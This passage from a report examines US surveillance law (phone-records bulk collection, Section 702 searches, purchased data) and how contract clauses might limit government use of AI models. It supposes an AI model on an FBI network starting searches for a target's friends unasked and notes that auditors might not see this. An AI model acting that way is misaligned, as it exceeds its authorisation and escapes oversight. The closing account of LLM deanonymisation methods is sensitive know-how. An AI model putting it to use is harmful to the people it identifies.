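Astral Codex Ten notes that Clapper was under oath and attributes his answer to the agencies' vocabulary, in which officials "gather" data when they build a database and "collect" it only when they search the database. A Pentagon regulation of the time gave this usage some support, since it counted electronic data as collected only after someone had processed it into intelligible form. Clapper himself first explained the answer by comparing collecting data to taking a book off a shelf and reading it. He later told the Senate committee that his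 answer had been wrong and that he had not been thinking of Section 215.

The second explanation makes the first less convincing. Still, an official who used the special vocabulary could publicly deny the programme without thinking they were lying. Once the programme was public, the government no longer needed the distinction, and it titled its own legal defence *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013). Since 2016 the Pentagon's general intelligence rules have counted information as collected when an agency receives it.

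Other phrases still have narrow official meanings. Astral Codex Ten reports that the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching its databases en masse, which it says it does not do, and not for building them. This may be how the Pentagon's spokesman could say in February 2026 that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. A contract that bans "mass surveillance" without defining it lets the customer use its own definition.

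### The leak and the ruling

The *Guardian* revealed the programme on June 5, 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that newspapers had reported bulk collection of phone records before then, and that opponents had challenged it in court. But secrecy made these challenges very hard to win. Earlier in 2013, in a case about a different surveillance law, the Supreme Court had ruled that lawyers and advocacy groups could not sue because they could not show that the government was likely to monitor them. The leaked order was addressed to a company that served the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the ACLU could show that the NSA was taking its records.

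The government now had to defend its interpretation in public. Its white paper repeated the 2006 argument that analysing records in bulk was the only practical way to find hidden connections between terrorists. The passage is quoted in *Working Thread, Section 215 White Paper*, a post on emptywheel, the journalist Marcy Wheeler's surveillance blog. The government also argued that Congress had known of the court's interpretation and had twice extended Section 215 without change. Another emptywheel post, *The Phone Dragnet White Paper, Revisited*, objects that the administration did not give Congress all the past rulings until August 2010, after the first extension.

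PCLOB rejected both arguments, three members to two. The majority concluded that if "relevant" covered every call record in the country, the word would have no limit. They also refused to treat the extensions as approval, because that would undermine the public's ability to know the law and hold representatives responsible for their votes. The two dissenters thought the government's interpretation was at least reasonable, and many judges had accepted it.

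A federal district judge ruled for the government in December 2013, but on May 7, 2015, a unanimous panel of the Second Circuit appeals court disagreed in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The law firm Steptoe quotes the main passage, in which the judges called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government was treating records as relevant because the NSA might someday find something useful among them. Section 215 required records to be relevant to an actual investigation, and the judges held that the government had not shown this.

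The panel did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and it did not order the NSA to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* notes that Section 215 was due to expire on June 1 and that Congress was already debating its renewal. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 after a six-month transition. The phone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request them using a specific term such as a phone number.

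Later that month a surveillance-court judge allowed the NSA to resume bulk collection until the transition ended, because the Second Circuit's rulings do not bind the surveillance court. Collection ended in late November, more than six months after the appeals court found that the statute did not authorise it.

### Whether the programme worked

The legal argument depended on the factual claim that only bulk collection would work, so the programme's results matter to the law as well as to policy. The government gave three reasons for keeping the archive. Analysts could search it almost at once, whereas demanding records from each phone company might take days or longer. It went back five years, while phone companies had to keep records for only 18 months. It also showed connections that investigators might otherwise miss. For instance, if a suspect called a number that looked harmless, investigators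 might never ask for that number's records and so never learn that its owner also called a second suspect.

After the leak, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programmes had contributed. PCLOB examined the twelve that involved Section 215 and found none in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown terrorism suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. The records had mostly given investigators further leads on people they already knew about or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. Those leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

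The board accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a single tool seldom stops a plot, so its finding does not prove that the archive was worthless. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the government's repeated statements to the surveillance court that the programme was vital, which Walton had relied on in 2009. The judges had heard only from the government, and until the leak nobody outside the government could test the claim.

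### Secret interpretations today

The USA FREEDOM Act also required the government to review significant surveillance-court opinions for release. The requirement does not cover interpretations that officials adopt without asking the court, and it works only if the government carries out the review. Both gaps were in dispute in 2026.

Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, and the Snowden leak confirmed that a secret interpretation existed. He now gives a similar warning about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. In a March 10 speech, *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* (2026), he told the Senate that the government was relying on "secret law" in two ways.

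Wyden could describe only one of them. In 2024 Congress let the government compel anyone with access to communications to help collect them, and he thinks this could include people who repair cable boxes. The Biden administration promised to use this power only in narrow circumstances, which it kept secret, and Wyden doubts that the next administration feels bound by the promise. The other matter remains classified, so Wyden could say only that it directly affects Americans' privacy rights, that several administrations had refused to disclose it, and that people would be "stunned" when they learned of it.

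By April the director of national intelligence had also turned Wyden down, he reported in *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms* (2026). Wyden had left a classified explanation in a secure room for other senators, and he sent one to the House. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, read it along with a classified court ruling and announced that the Constitution required him to vote against renewing Section 702, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Members of both parties therefore confirm that a secret interpretation exists, but neither Wyden nor Massie can say how many people it affects. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* concludes that it almost certainly means mass surveillance, a claim Wyden has not made.

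In a separate ruling on March 17, 2026, which Massie read, the surveillance court found problems with how agencies were complying with Section 702. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days, in a letter that Senator Wyden's office reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Techdirt's *Senator Wyden Again Tells Trump Administration It Owes The Public Access* (2026) reports that the executive branch ignored the request.

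The 180-day period for releasing the ruling ended on September 13. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026) describes a letter in which Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. The opinion was still secret on November 24, when the privacy group EPIC sued for its release.

The administration has said very little in public about either matter. The law lets it withhold material to protect intelligence sources and methods. That can be a good reason to black out parts of an opinion, but it is a weaker reason to hide how a court reads a public statute. The sharpest reply to Wyden came from Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee and had signed the letter asking for the ruling's release. In a Senate exchange reported by The Intercept (2026), he warned of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material". Cotton may be right that Wyden's summary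 was unfair, but only people with a security clearance can check.

An agency may also depart from its published rules. In his March speech Wyden complained that Joshua Rudd, the general nominated to run the NSA, would neither rule out secretly breaking the agency's public policies nor promise to tell the Intelligence Committee if that happened. If Wyden is right, a contract that copies a public policy gives a supplier less assurance than its wording suggests. Wyden also asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information about Americans from bulk surveillance, and none denied it.

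### A usage restriction in 2010

Suppose that in 2010 a developer had supplied the NSA with an AI model that could analyse call records on the agency's closed network. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the NSA could have used the model on the records of millions of people, within the surveillance court's rules. Its lawyers could have told the developer in good faith that this was lawful, since they had a court order and renewed it every ninety days. The developer's lawyers could not have learned from the text of Section 215 that the programme existed.

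A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would probably not have changed much in 2010 either. The developer could not have objected to a programme it had never heard of. The phone companies, which supplied the records, knew about it, but the court's orders forbade them to tell anyone except their lawyers, the people needed to carry out the order and anyone the FBI approved. The few officials who knew about both the programme and the contract might have decided that the ban did not apply, since each search of the archive began with an approved suspect and nobody listened to the calls. The NSA had misread the surveillance court's orders for more than two years, and it would have had less reason to read a supplier's terms strictly than a court's orders.

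More precise wording would have left less room for this. A contract could have forbidden bulk analysis of Americans' records, whatever legal authority the agency cited and whether or not a person looked at them. An NSA lawyer would have struggled to reconcile that with three-step searches, each of which could reach hundreds of thousands of phone numbers. The lawyer could have kept the model away from the call records or asked the developer for an exception. The developer would have learned from even a heavily censored request that something was going on. But the NSA could also have used other software.

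The restriction would have made more difference after the *Guardian* published its story in June 2013. A developer whose contract banned bulk analysis could have demanded an explanation that week and withheld its next model if the answer was unsatisfactory, without waiting almost two years for the Second Circuit to rule on what "relevant" meant. Under an any-lawful-use clause, a developer would have had no clear contractual ground to object while the surveillance court kept approving the programme, which it did until late 2015.

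## Searching foreign-intelligence databases for Americans

The phone-records programme ended in 2015, but intelligence agencies still hold the contents of Americans' emails, messages and calls, which they pick up while monitoring foreigners. The main legal basis is Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets analysts search the stored messages for a named American without a warrant. The government calls this a "U.S. person query" and critics call it a "backdoor search".

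### How an American's messages reach the database

Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. They attach procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. The court approves the certification and procedures but does not approve individual targets.

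Analysts then pick foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and likely to have such intelligence, and enter their phone numbers or email addresses. American communications companies must hand over the targets' messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, counted about 350,000 targets in 2025, up from about 269,000 two years earlier. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) stresses that every target requires a separate decision and that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection.

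If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the agencies receive the cousin's messages too. This is called incidental collection, and the cousin need not be suspected of anything. In a fact sheet defending the law, House Intelligence Committee Democrats point out that an American's information enters the database only if a target is talking to or about that person. This limits collection, but with 350,000 targets, the database can still include many Americans.

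The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can each search their own share of the messages. An analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. The FBI's share covered only 3 percent of targets in 2025, but its searches matter most to people in the United States because the FBI can investigate and arrest them.

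The NSA also collects abroad under Executive Order 12333, for example from foreign cables and satellite links. No court approves this collection or the rules for searching what it brings in. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an undersea cable that the NSA taps to find al-Qaeda's messages. If the tap also picks up data on millions of Americans, the agency may keep the data and search it for particular people. ODNI's yearly counts of searches for Americans cover only searches of Section 702 data.

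### Which rules officials can change

An any-lawful-use clause would include all of the following rules, but officials can change some of them much more easily than others.

| Rule | Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets must be foreigners believed to be abroad | Section 702 | Congress |
| The FBI needs prior approval and a written reason to search for an American | 2024 amendments to Section 702 | Congress |
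| A search must be tailored and likely to find foreign intelligence | Agencies' querying procedures | The attorney general, if the surveillance court agrees |
| An FBI lawyer, not only a supervisor, must approve the search | FBI policy | FBI leaders |
| Limits on keeping and searching Americans' messages collected under Executive Order 12333 | Procedures under the order | The attorney general and the agencies; the president can change the order |

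Who must approve a search can depend on the FBI's internal policy. The 2024 amendments allow either a supervisor or a lawyer to give approval, but the FBI chose to require a lawyer. In 2025 its leaders decided against relaxing this requirement for some searches, but told the Justice Department's inspector general that they might do so later.

### How well the limits held

The Justice Department began finding many more improper FBI searches in about 2016, according to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Some employees fundamentally misunderstood the standard for searches. They often used batch jobs, which run many searches at once under a single justification, so one mistake could produce many improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment.

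The FBI changed its systems in 2019, but the violations continued. A court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, described a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were tied closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard. The FBI also improperly searched for protesters, journalists and members of Congress.

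The number of searches then fell sharply. Each year in the table runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

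Part of the fall comes from the new counting method, since the old method gave a count of about 200,000 for 2022. The FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default. At least 3,934 of the 2025 search terms concerned people under FBI investigation, and at least 786 were meant mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of hackers.

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. It wrote several of the FBI's existing reforms into law and required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. It also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had made all the required changes to its search rules and that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped. Most remaining errors were administrative,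 such as typing mistakes. But the inspector general had only one year of searches to examine and would not conclude that the problem was over.

These findings cover only searches that the FBI recorded as searches. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an FBI tool that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let agents select particular people and read their messages. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that the FBI had not treated these selections as queries, so it had not counted them, and agents had probably not sought approval or written down their reasons. The department took months to decide whether they were queries, and the tool stayed in use until early 2025. The department told the court that it lacked the historical data, so no one can now check whether the searches were justified.

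The surveillance court's secret ruling of March 2026 reportedly concerns similar tools. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that favours a warrant requirement, the FBI was using another filter, and the NSA and CIA had their own. *Senators* reports that the court objected that such filters let analysts avoid the required approvals and records, but still authorised another year of surveillance. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that the tools work on lists of people whose information analysts have already pulled from the main database. The agencies may have reasoned that sorting the results of a search is not another search. If so, the published totals for all three agencies are too low.

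### Whether a search needs a warrant

The government argues that a search gathers nothing new, because the agencies already hold the messages lawfully. Critics reply that the agencies could collect them without a warrant only because they were targeting a foreigner. An agent who wants an American's messages would normally need a judge's approval, and the search avoids that requirement.

The main case is *United States v. Hasbajrami*. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, in 2011 as he was leaving to join a terrorist group abroad. The government told him about the warrantless surveillance only after he had pleaded guilty. In 2019 a unanimous panel of the Second Circuit held that collecting his messages incidentally was lawful, but that searching them later was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. It sent the case back to the trial court, which ruled in December 2024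 that the searches had been unconstitutional because agents had neither a warrant nor a valid exception. The judge still refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, and the surveillance court has continued to approve searches without warrants. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits had earlier upheld Section 702 collection without deciding whether later searches of the collected data need a warrant. In 2024, an amendment requiring warrants for these searches failed in the House by one vote.

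The lower numbers have changed the practical argument over a warrant rule. When the FBI ran 200,000 searches a year, the government could say that requiring warrants would overwhelm the courts. Just Security argues that a few thousand searches would be manageable, especially since most proposals let agents check whether the American was in contact with a target before going to a judge. But some FBI and Justice Department officials told DOJ OIG they worried agents were already running too few searches and might miss a threat. A warrant rule could also delay searches meant to protect a victim, since there may be no evidence against the person searched for, although the proposals include exceptions for security needs.

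### The lapse of Section 702

The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until April 20, 2026, and Congress then postponed the deadline to April 30. The House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher criminal penalties for abuse but no general warrant requirement. The Senate would not take it up, and Congress instead moved the deadline to June 12. Shortly before that date, President Trump named Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, acting director of national intelligence, and renewal lost most of its Democratic support. The law expired on June 12.

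Collection continued because existing authorisations remain valid until they run out, and the surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Companies must still comply with the government's demands, though they can challenge them before that court. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that the court's approval lasts until March 17, 2027.

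After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target whose messages it wanted to collect inside the United States, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In 2025, FISA's individual orders covered only 606 targets in total. Individual orders could hardly replace Section 702, so the government would have to give up many targets or find another legal basis.

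In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Such an order could direct more collection abroad, but FISA limits what a president can order inside the country without a court. The lapse also removed the sections of FISA that required a court order before agencies target an American abroad. New surveillance of Americans abroad would probably depend on Executive Order 12333, under which the attorney general decides instead of a judge.

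In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and asked for a warrant requirement. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether to include it.

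### The overseers in 2026

The surveillance court, eleven federal judges chosen by the chief justice, can turn the government down. In February 2025 it refused to approve collection on drug trafficking until the NSA and CIA adopted a stricter rule for Americans' information, and it approved the revised version in April. It can also appoint outside advisers on privacy or technology, who can challenge the government's case. But the court relies heavily on the government to report its own mistakes, as it did with the FBI's filtering tool.

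Inspectors general can investigate an agency without waiting for it to report its own violations. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, but not the Justice Department's. The FBI also has an office that audits searches, which had more than a dozen vacancies when the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed it. FBI leaders decided in March 2025 to fold the office into another division, and its head resigned the following month.

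In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the watchdog PCLOB. That left it with one member and without the quorum it needs to open new investigations like the one into phone records. It still published a report that September on the agencies' privacy policies.

The congressional intelligence committees receive compliance reports and can read secret rulings. Their leaders from both parties failed to get the March ruling published. Congress's main leverage is the expiry date, because the agencies need its consent to keep the programme. The law's transition rules weaken that leverage by letting collection continue for up to a year after Congress refuses.

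### Why people who were searched rarely sue

Agencies don't notify Americans whose messages they search for, so few people can offer the proof that the Supreme Court has required since 2013 to challenge surveillance in court. The ACLU had a leaked court order, but individual searches leave no such public document.

Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging the surveillance, since prosecutors must tell them when they intend to use evidence that comes from it. ODNI reports that the government gave notice that it planned to use certain FISA information in six criminal proceedings in 2025. Civil plaintiffs may lose even with good evidence that they were surveilled. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, argued that the NSA was almost certainly copying some of its traffic, but in 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because defending it would have required the government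 to reveal state secrets. As a result, judges who hear mainly from the government decide whether most searches are legal.

### A model that summarises and a model that scans

Suppose an FBI agent gets approval to search for the cousin in Chicago, and an AI model on the bureau's closed network reads and summarizes the 4,000 messages that come back. The law does not forbid this if the search was proper, because the agent could have read every message. But the model might mention the cousin's messages about her divorce, which a busy agent would probably have skipped. The agencies' procedures limit what they may keep and share about Americans, and the attorney general can revise those limits with the surveillance court's approval.

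The model might also search for the cousin's friends without being asked, a version of the risk Amodei raised with the Pentagon. Each new search for an American would need its own approval and written reason. The Justice Department's audit would cover logged searches, but auditors might not see how the model used the results. The developer would see neither the searches nor how the model used the results. A ban on mass surveillance would add nothing, since the agent was looking for one person. A technical safeguard that stopped the model from starting searches by itself would be more useful, although it would mostly enforce an existing rule.

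Suppose the agency asks the model to read every stored message and list Americans who seem sympathetic to a foreign group. On an ordinary reading, the rules forbid this because the agency has no specific facts about most of the people and has not tailored the search. But FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve Americans' communications. An agency lawyer could argue that a model reading the messages one by one uses no search terms, so the requirements for approval, a written reason and an audit don't apply. The surveillance court might well reject that argument, but it would first have to learn of the scan. If the agency had collected the messages under Executive Order 12333, the court would have no role.

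The cousin could not discover the scan, and the published statistics would omit it if the agency did not count it as a query. A contract could add more here by banning any process that singles out Americans from stored communications without specific facts about each person, whether or not the agency calls it a query and whatever law it cites. That ban would remain in force even if Section 702 expired or the attorney general rewrote the procedures. A ban on "mass surveillance" that did not define the term would again let the agency define it.

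The stricter wording would block some searches meant to protect Americans. Officials might want to scan the same database for American hospitals that foreign hackers were about to attack, without knowing in advance which ones. A developer could allow scans meant to warn victims, as long as the agency did not use the results against them. On a classified network, however, the developer would have to rely on the agency to say which kind of scan it was running.

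## Buying Americans' data and analysing it with AI

Intelligence agencies also buy information about Americans. Phone apps, cars, websites and advertisers record where people go and what they read, and companies called data brokers collect and sell these records. The agencies call this commercially available information. No judge approves these purchases, and the rules for Section 702 do not apply to them.

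Bulk purchases of Americans' data were probably the main obstacle in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. The Spokesman-Review, relying on *New York Times* reporting, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material the agency gathers under FISA. The company objected to the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* quotes the *Times*'s examples of such data, which include geolocation and web-browsing records. Anthropic therefore seems to have accepted surveillance authorized by statute but refused a kind that the government considers lawful without statutory authorization. Of the disputed uses, this one is the most likely to be both lawful and prohibited by a developer's terms.

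### Records that companies hold

In two cases in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a customer's bank records or the phone numbers a person dials. It reasoned that anyone who gives information to a company accepts the risk that the company will pass it on to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it to everything a smartphone sends to a company, the police could get most people's emails, photographs and location records without a warrant.

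The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), by five votes to four. Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over a week of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The majority held that this was a search because the records gave a near-complete account of his movements, including visits to places such as doctors' offices. It also doubted that people choose to share such records, since they can hardly live without a phone. But it left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search, and it did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security.

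The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled the question of shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, the police got a warrant that required Google to report every phone within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. Google returned anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine, whose movements they traced over two hours, and then to three. Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

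On June 29, six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, however short the period. Google's records could place a phone within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, whereas the records in Carpenter's case placed him within an area of up to four square miles. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning on Google's location feature, because people do not truly share information with a company just by using their phones in ordinary ways. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

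Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Chatrie had opted in, that the records covered a short time and a public place, and that Google now keeps this data on users' own phones, so the same request would return nothing. The ruling still matters for other companies. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations with no stated limit on how long it keeps them.

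### Whether payment makes a difference

In both cases the police had compelled a company to hand over records, but a broker sells them willingly. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts have not squarely decided whether the Constitution treats bought records the same way as compelled ones. The government thinks it treats them differently. In a letter that Senator Wyden released in January 2024, Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, wrote that he knew of no law or ruling that required a court order for data equally available to foreign adversaries, companies and private people. On this view, an officer can buy a location database without a warrant, just as he can buy a newspaper.

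Most agencies treat buying data as a valid way around the Fourth Amendment, but some have concluded that the amendment does regulate these purchases, according to *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024). Tokson, a law professor, thinks the Constitution protects much of this data and questions the assumption that a purchase can never be a search.

*Chatrie* strengthened that side. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if people do not give up their privacy by using an app, it makes little sense for that privacy to depend on whether the government bought the data. A user who has not truly shared her location with Google has hardly shared it with a broker she has never heard of. The government could answer that she accepted terms allowing the app to sell her data, but Kagan gave little weight to Google's consent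 prompts, which did not tell users how often the company would record their location.

The question may still take years to reach the Court. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that agencies keep their purchases secret, so there is little to challenge, and that Chatrie's case had been running for seven years. They also expect the government to keep finding legal distinctions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for instance, claims that buying records raises no Fourth Amendment concern if they carry a phone's advertising ID instead of its number, although a buyer can often work out whose ID it is. Since the Court did not consider national security collection in *Carpenter*, the NSA would have a better argument than a police department.

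Congress could settle the matter sooner. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would renew Section 702 and, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Sources aren’t safe when surveillance is for sale*, stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying sensitive information that would otherwise require a warrant.

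### "Whatever they want"

Officials have less freedom to use purchased data than is commonly believed. Astral Codex Ten, for example, claims that once the government has bought data from a company such as Facebook, officials can do "whatever they want with it", with an exception for some phone location records.

Facebook could not lawfully sell the government its users' private messages. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops companies that carry messages from disclosing the contents of those messages to outsiders, or customer records to the government, except in listed circumstances such as a court order or the user's consent. Government lawyers left this law out of their 2006 application for the phone-records programme. But the Act does not bind a broker that has bought location records from a weather app, so brokers can sell the government records that a phone company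 cannot.

A second set of limits comes from the attorney general's guidelines under Executive Order 12333. For the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the main text is the Defense Department's Manual 5240.01, from 2016. It treats anything the public can buy as "publicly available", so analysts may deliberately collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe an authorised intelligence mission requires it. But they may not collect it solely to monitor activities the First Amendment protects. They generally have five years to decide whether they may keep it, and must tailor their searches to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans. If a dataset is unusually large or sensitive, the head of the agency or a delegate must consider whether to collect it.

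The third layer is the most specific to purchases. ODNI issued a common framework for bought data in May 2024 and replaced it in early 2025 with the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The new framework's strictest rules cover "Sensitive CAI", meaning purchased data that contains either a substantial volume of identifying information about U.S. persons or more than a trivial amount on subjects such as their politics, religion, health or finances. Records that show a person's pattern of life over time also count, which should include most phone location histories.

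Before an agency buys such data, its lawyers must confirm that it has legal authority. Officials must assess the privacy risks, try to find out where the data came from and ask whether a filtered or anonymised version would do. They must then judge whether the data's value likely outweighs the remaining risks. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve the purchase, and the agency must record the reasons in writing. The framework also forbids agencies to use bought data to take action against a person based solely on that person's exercise of constitutional rights.

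An agency cannot lawfully buy a list of churchgoers just to harass them. But the agency assesses its own purchases, mainly by weighing benefits against drawbacks, and a determined official could usually satisfy that test. In an emergency, the agency may buy the data first and assess the purchase promptly afterwards. An exemption for research and development might also cover testing an AI model on Americans' data, provided the agency notifies ODNI and a review board oversees the work.

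Officials can also change these rules without Congress. The defence secretary and the attorney general can rewrite the manual, and the director of national intelligence can withdraw the framework. The U.S. Space Force (2026) issued a memorandum, which lapses after twelve months, telling its units to follow the framework, so the framework was still in use this year. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums*, the official list of such policies, notes that they are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". An any-lawful-use clause would probably leave a supplier with whatever rules survive that review.

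### What agencies have bought

In January 2021 the DIA told Wyden that it paid another agency for phone location data from around the world. The DIA put records from phones that appeared to be in the United States in a separate database, and it had given its staff permission to search that database five times in two and a half years. It also said that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such data.

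The NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, wrote to Wyden in December 2023 that the agency bought "netflow" records on Americans' internet traffic. The records show which computers connected to each other and when, but not the contents of the traffic, and can reveal which websites a person uses. Nakasone said the NSA used them for cyber defence and did not buy location data from phones known to be in use in the United States.

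The FBI's position shows how quickly a practice can change without any change in the law. In March 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, told the Senate that the bureau had once bought location data for a pilot project but, as far as he knew, no longer did so. On March 18, 2026, Senator Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" (FedScoop, 2026). According to Tom Uren (2026), in a security newsletter carried by Lawfare, Patel also defended the bureau's purchases as consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and said they had produced valuable intelligence.

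Immigration authorities' purchases are the best documented. Documents the ACLU obtained show that the broker Venntel offered to identify every device in a chosen area, and that it had traced one phone across the United States and Mexico. Customs and Border Protection used the data to study people's travel patterns. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Secret Service and the IRS as buyers too, and describes Webloc, a newer Penlink tool that uses smartphone location data. Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* cites reports that immigration officials have also used databases of insurance claims, medical bills and airline passengers.

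In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service had all bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments the law required. One employee had used the data to track coworkers. ODNI's framework would not have helped, because it does not apply to ICE or Customs and Border Protection, which are outside the intelligence community.

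The inspector general found these breaches by investigating the department from within, and outsiders have little information. In 2021 the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, asked a panel of advisers how the agencies used bought data. Their report, ODNI (2022), recommended that the agencies start by cataloguing what they had acquired, which suggests that nobody had a complete list. ODNI did not publish its first report on the subject until September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) says that report was short but contained new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some of what they spend. Federal law enforcement has published nothing similar.

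### What a language model changes

Amodei argued for a contractual ban on the grounds that this kind of surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. In the statement that Axios quoted, he wrote that each bought record may be harmless by itself, but AI can combine such records into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, automatically and for everyone. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, similarly warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful tool that it could use against Americans.

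AI adds less to the analysis of location records than to the analysis of text, because ordinary software has analysed location records for years. It can usually infer where a phone's owner lives from where the phone spends every night. The NSA also chained together millions of call records long before language models existed. Ordinary software could search text for particular words, but it could not tell what a writer meant or recognise that two posts referred to the same unnamed person.

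In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer details such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and tried to identify the people behind online accounts. In one experiment, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the direct identifiers, and gave what was left to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified about two thirds of the users, and when it gave an answer, it was right nine times in ten. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

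The team also built a cheaper system for matching two large sets of anonymous profiles. A model first extracts details that might identify each person, such as a job or a home town. The system converts these details into lists of numbers and uses them to quickly find the most similar profiles in the other set. A model then compares the best candidates and rejects weak matches. The team tested the system on Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles, on people who posted in different Reddit film communities, and on single Reddit accounts whose histories they had split in two. In the best case, it found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it made were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

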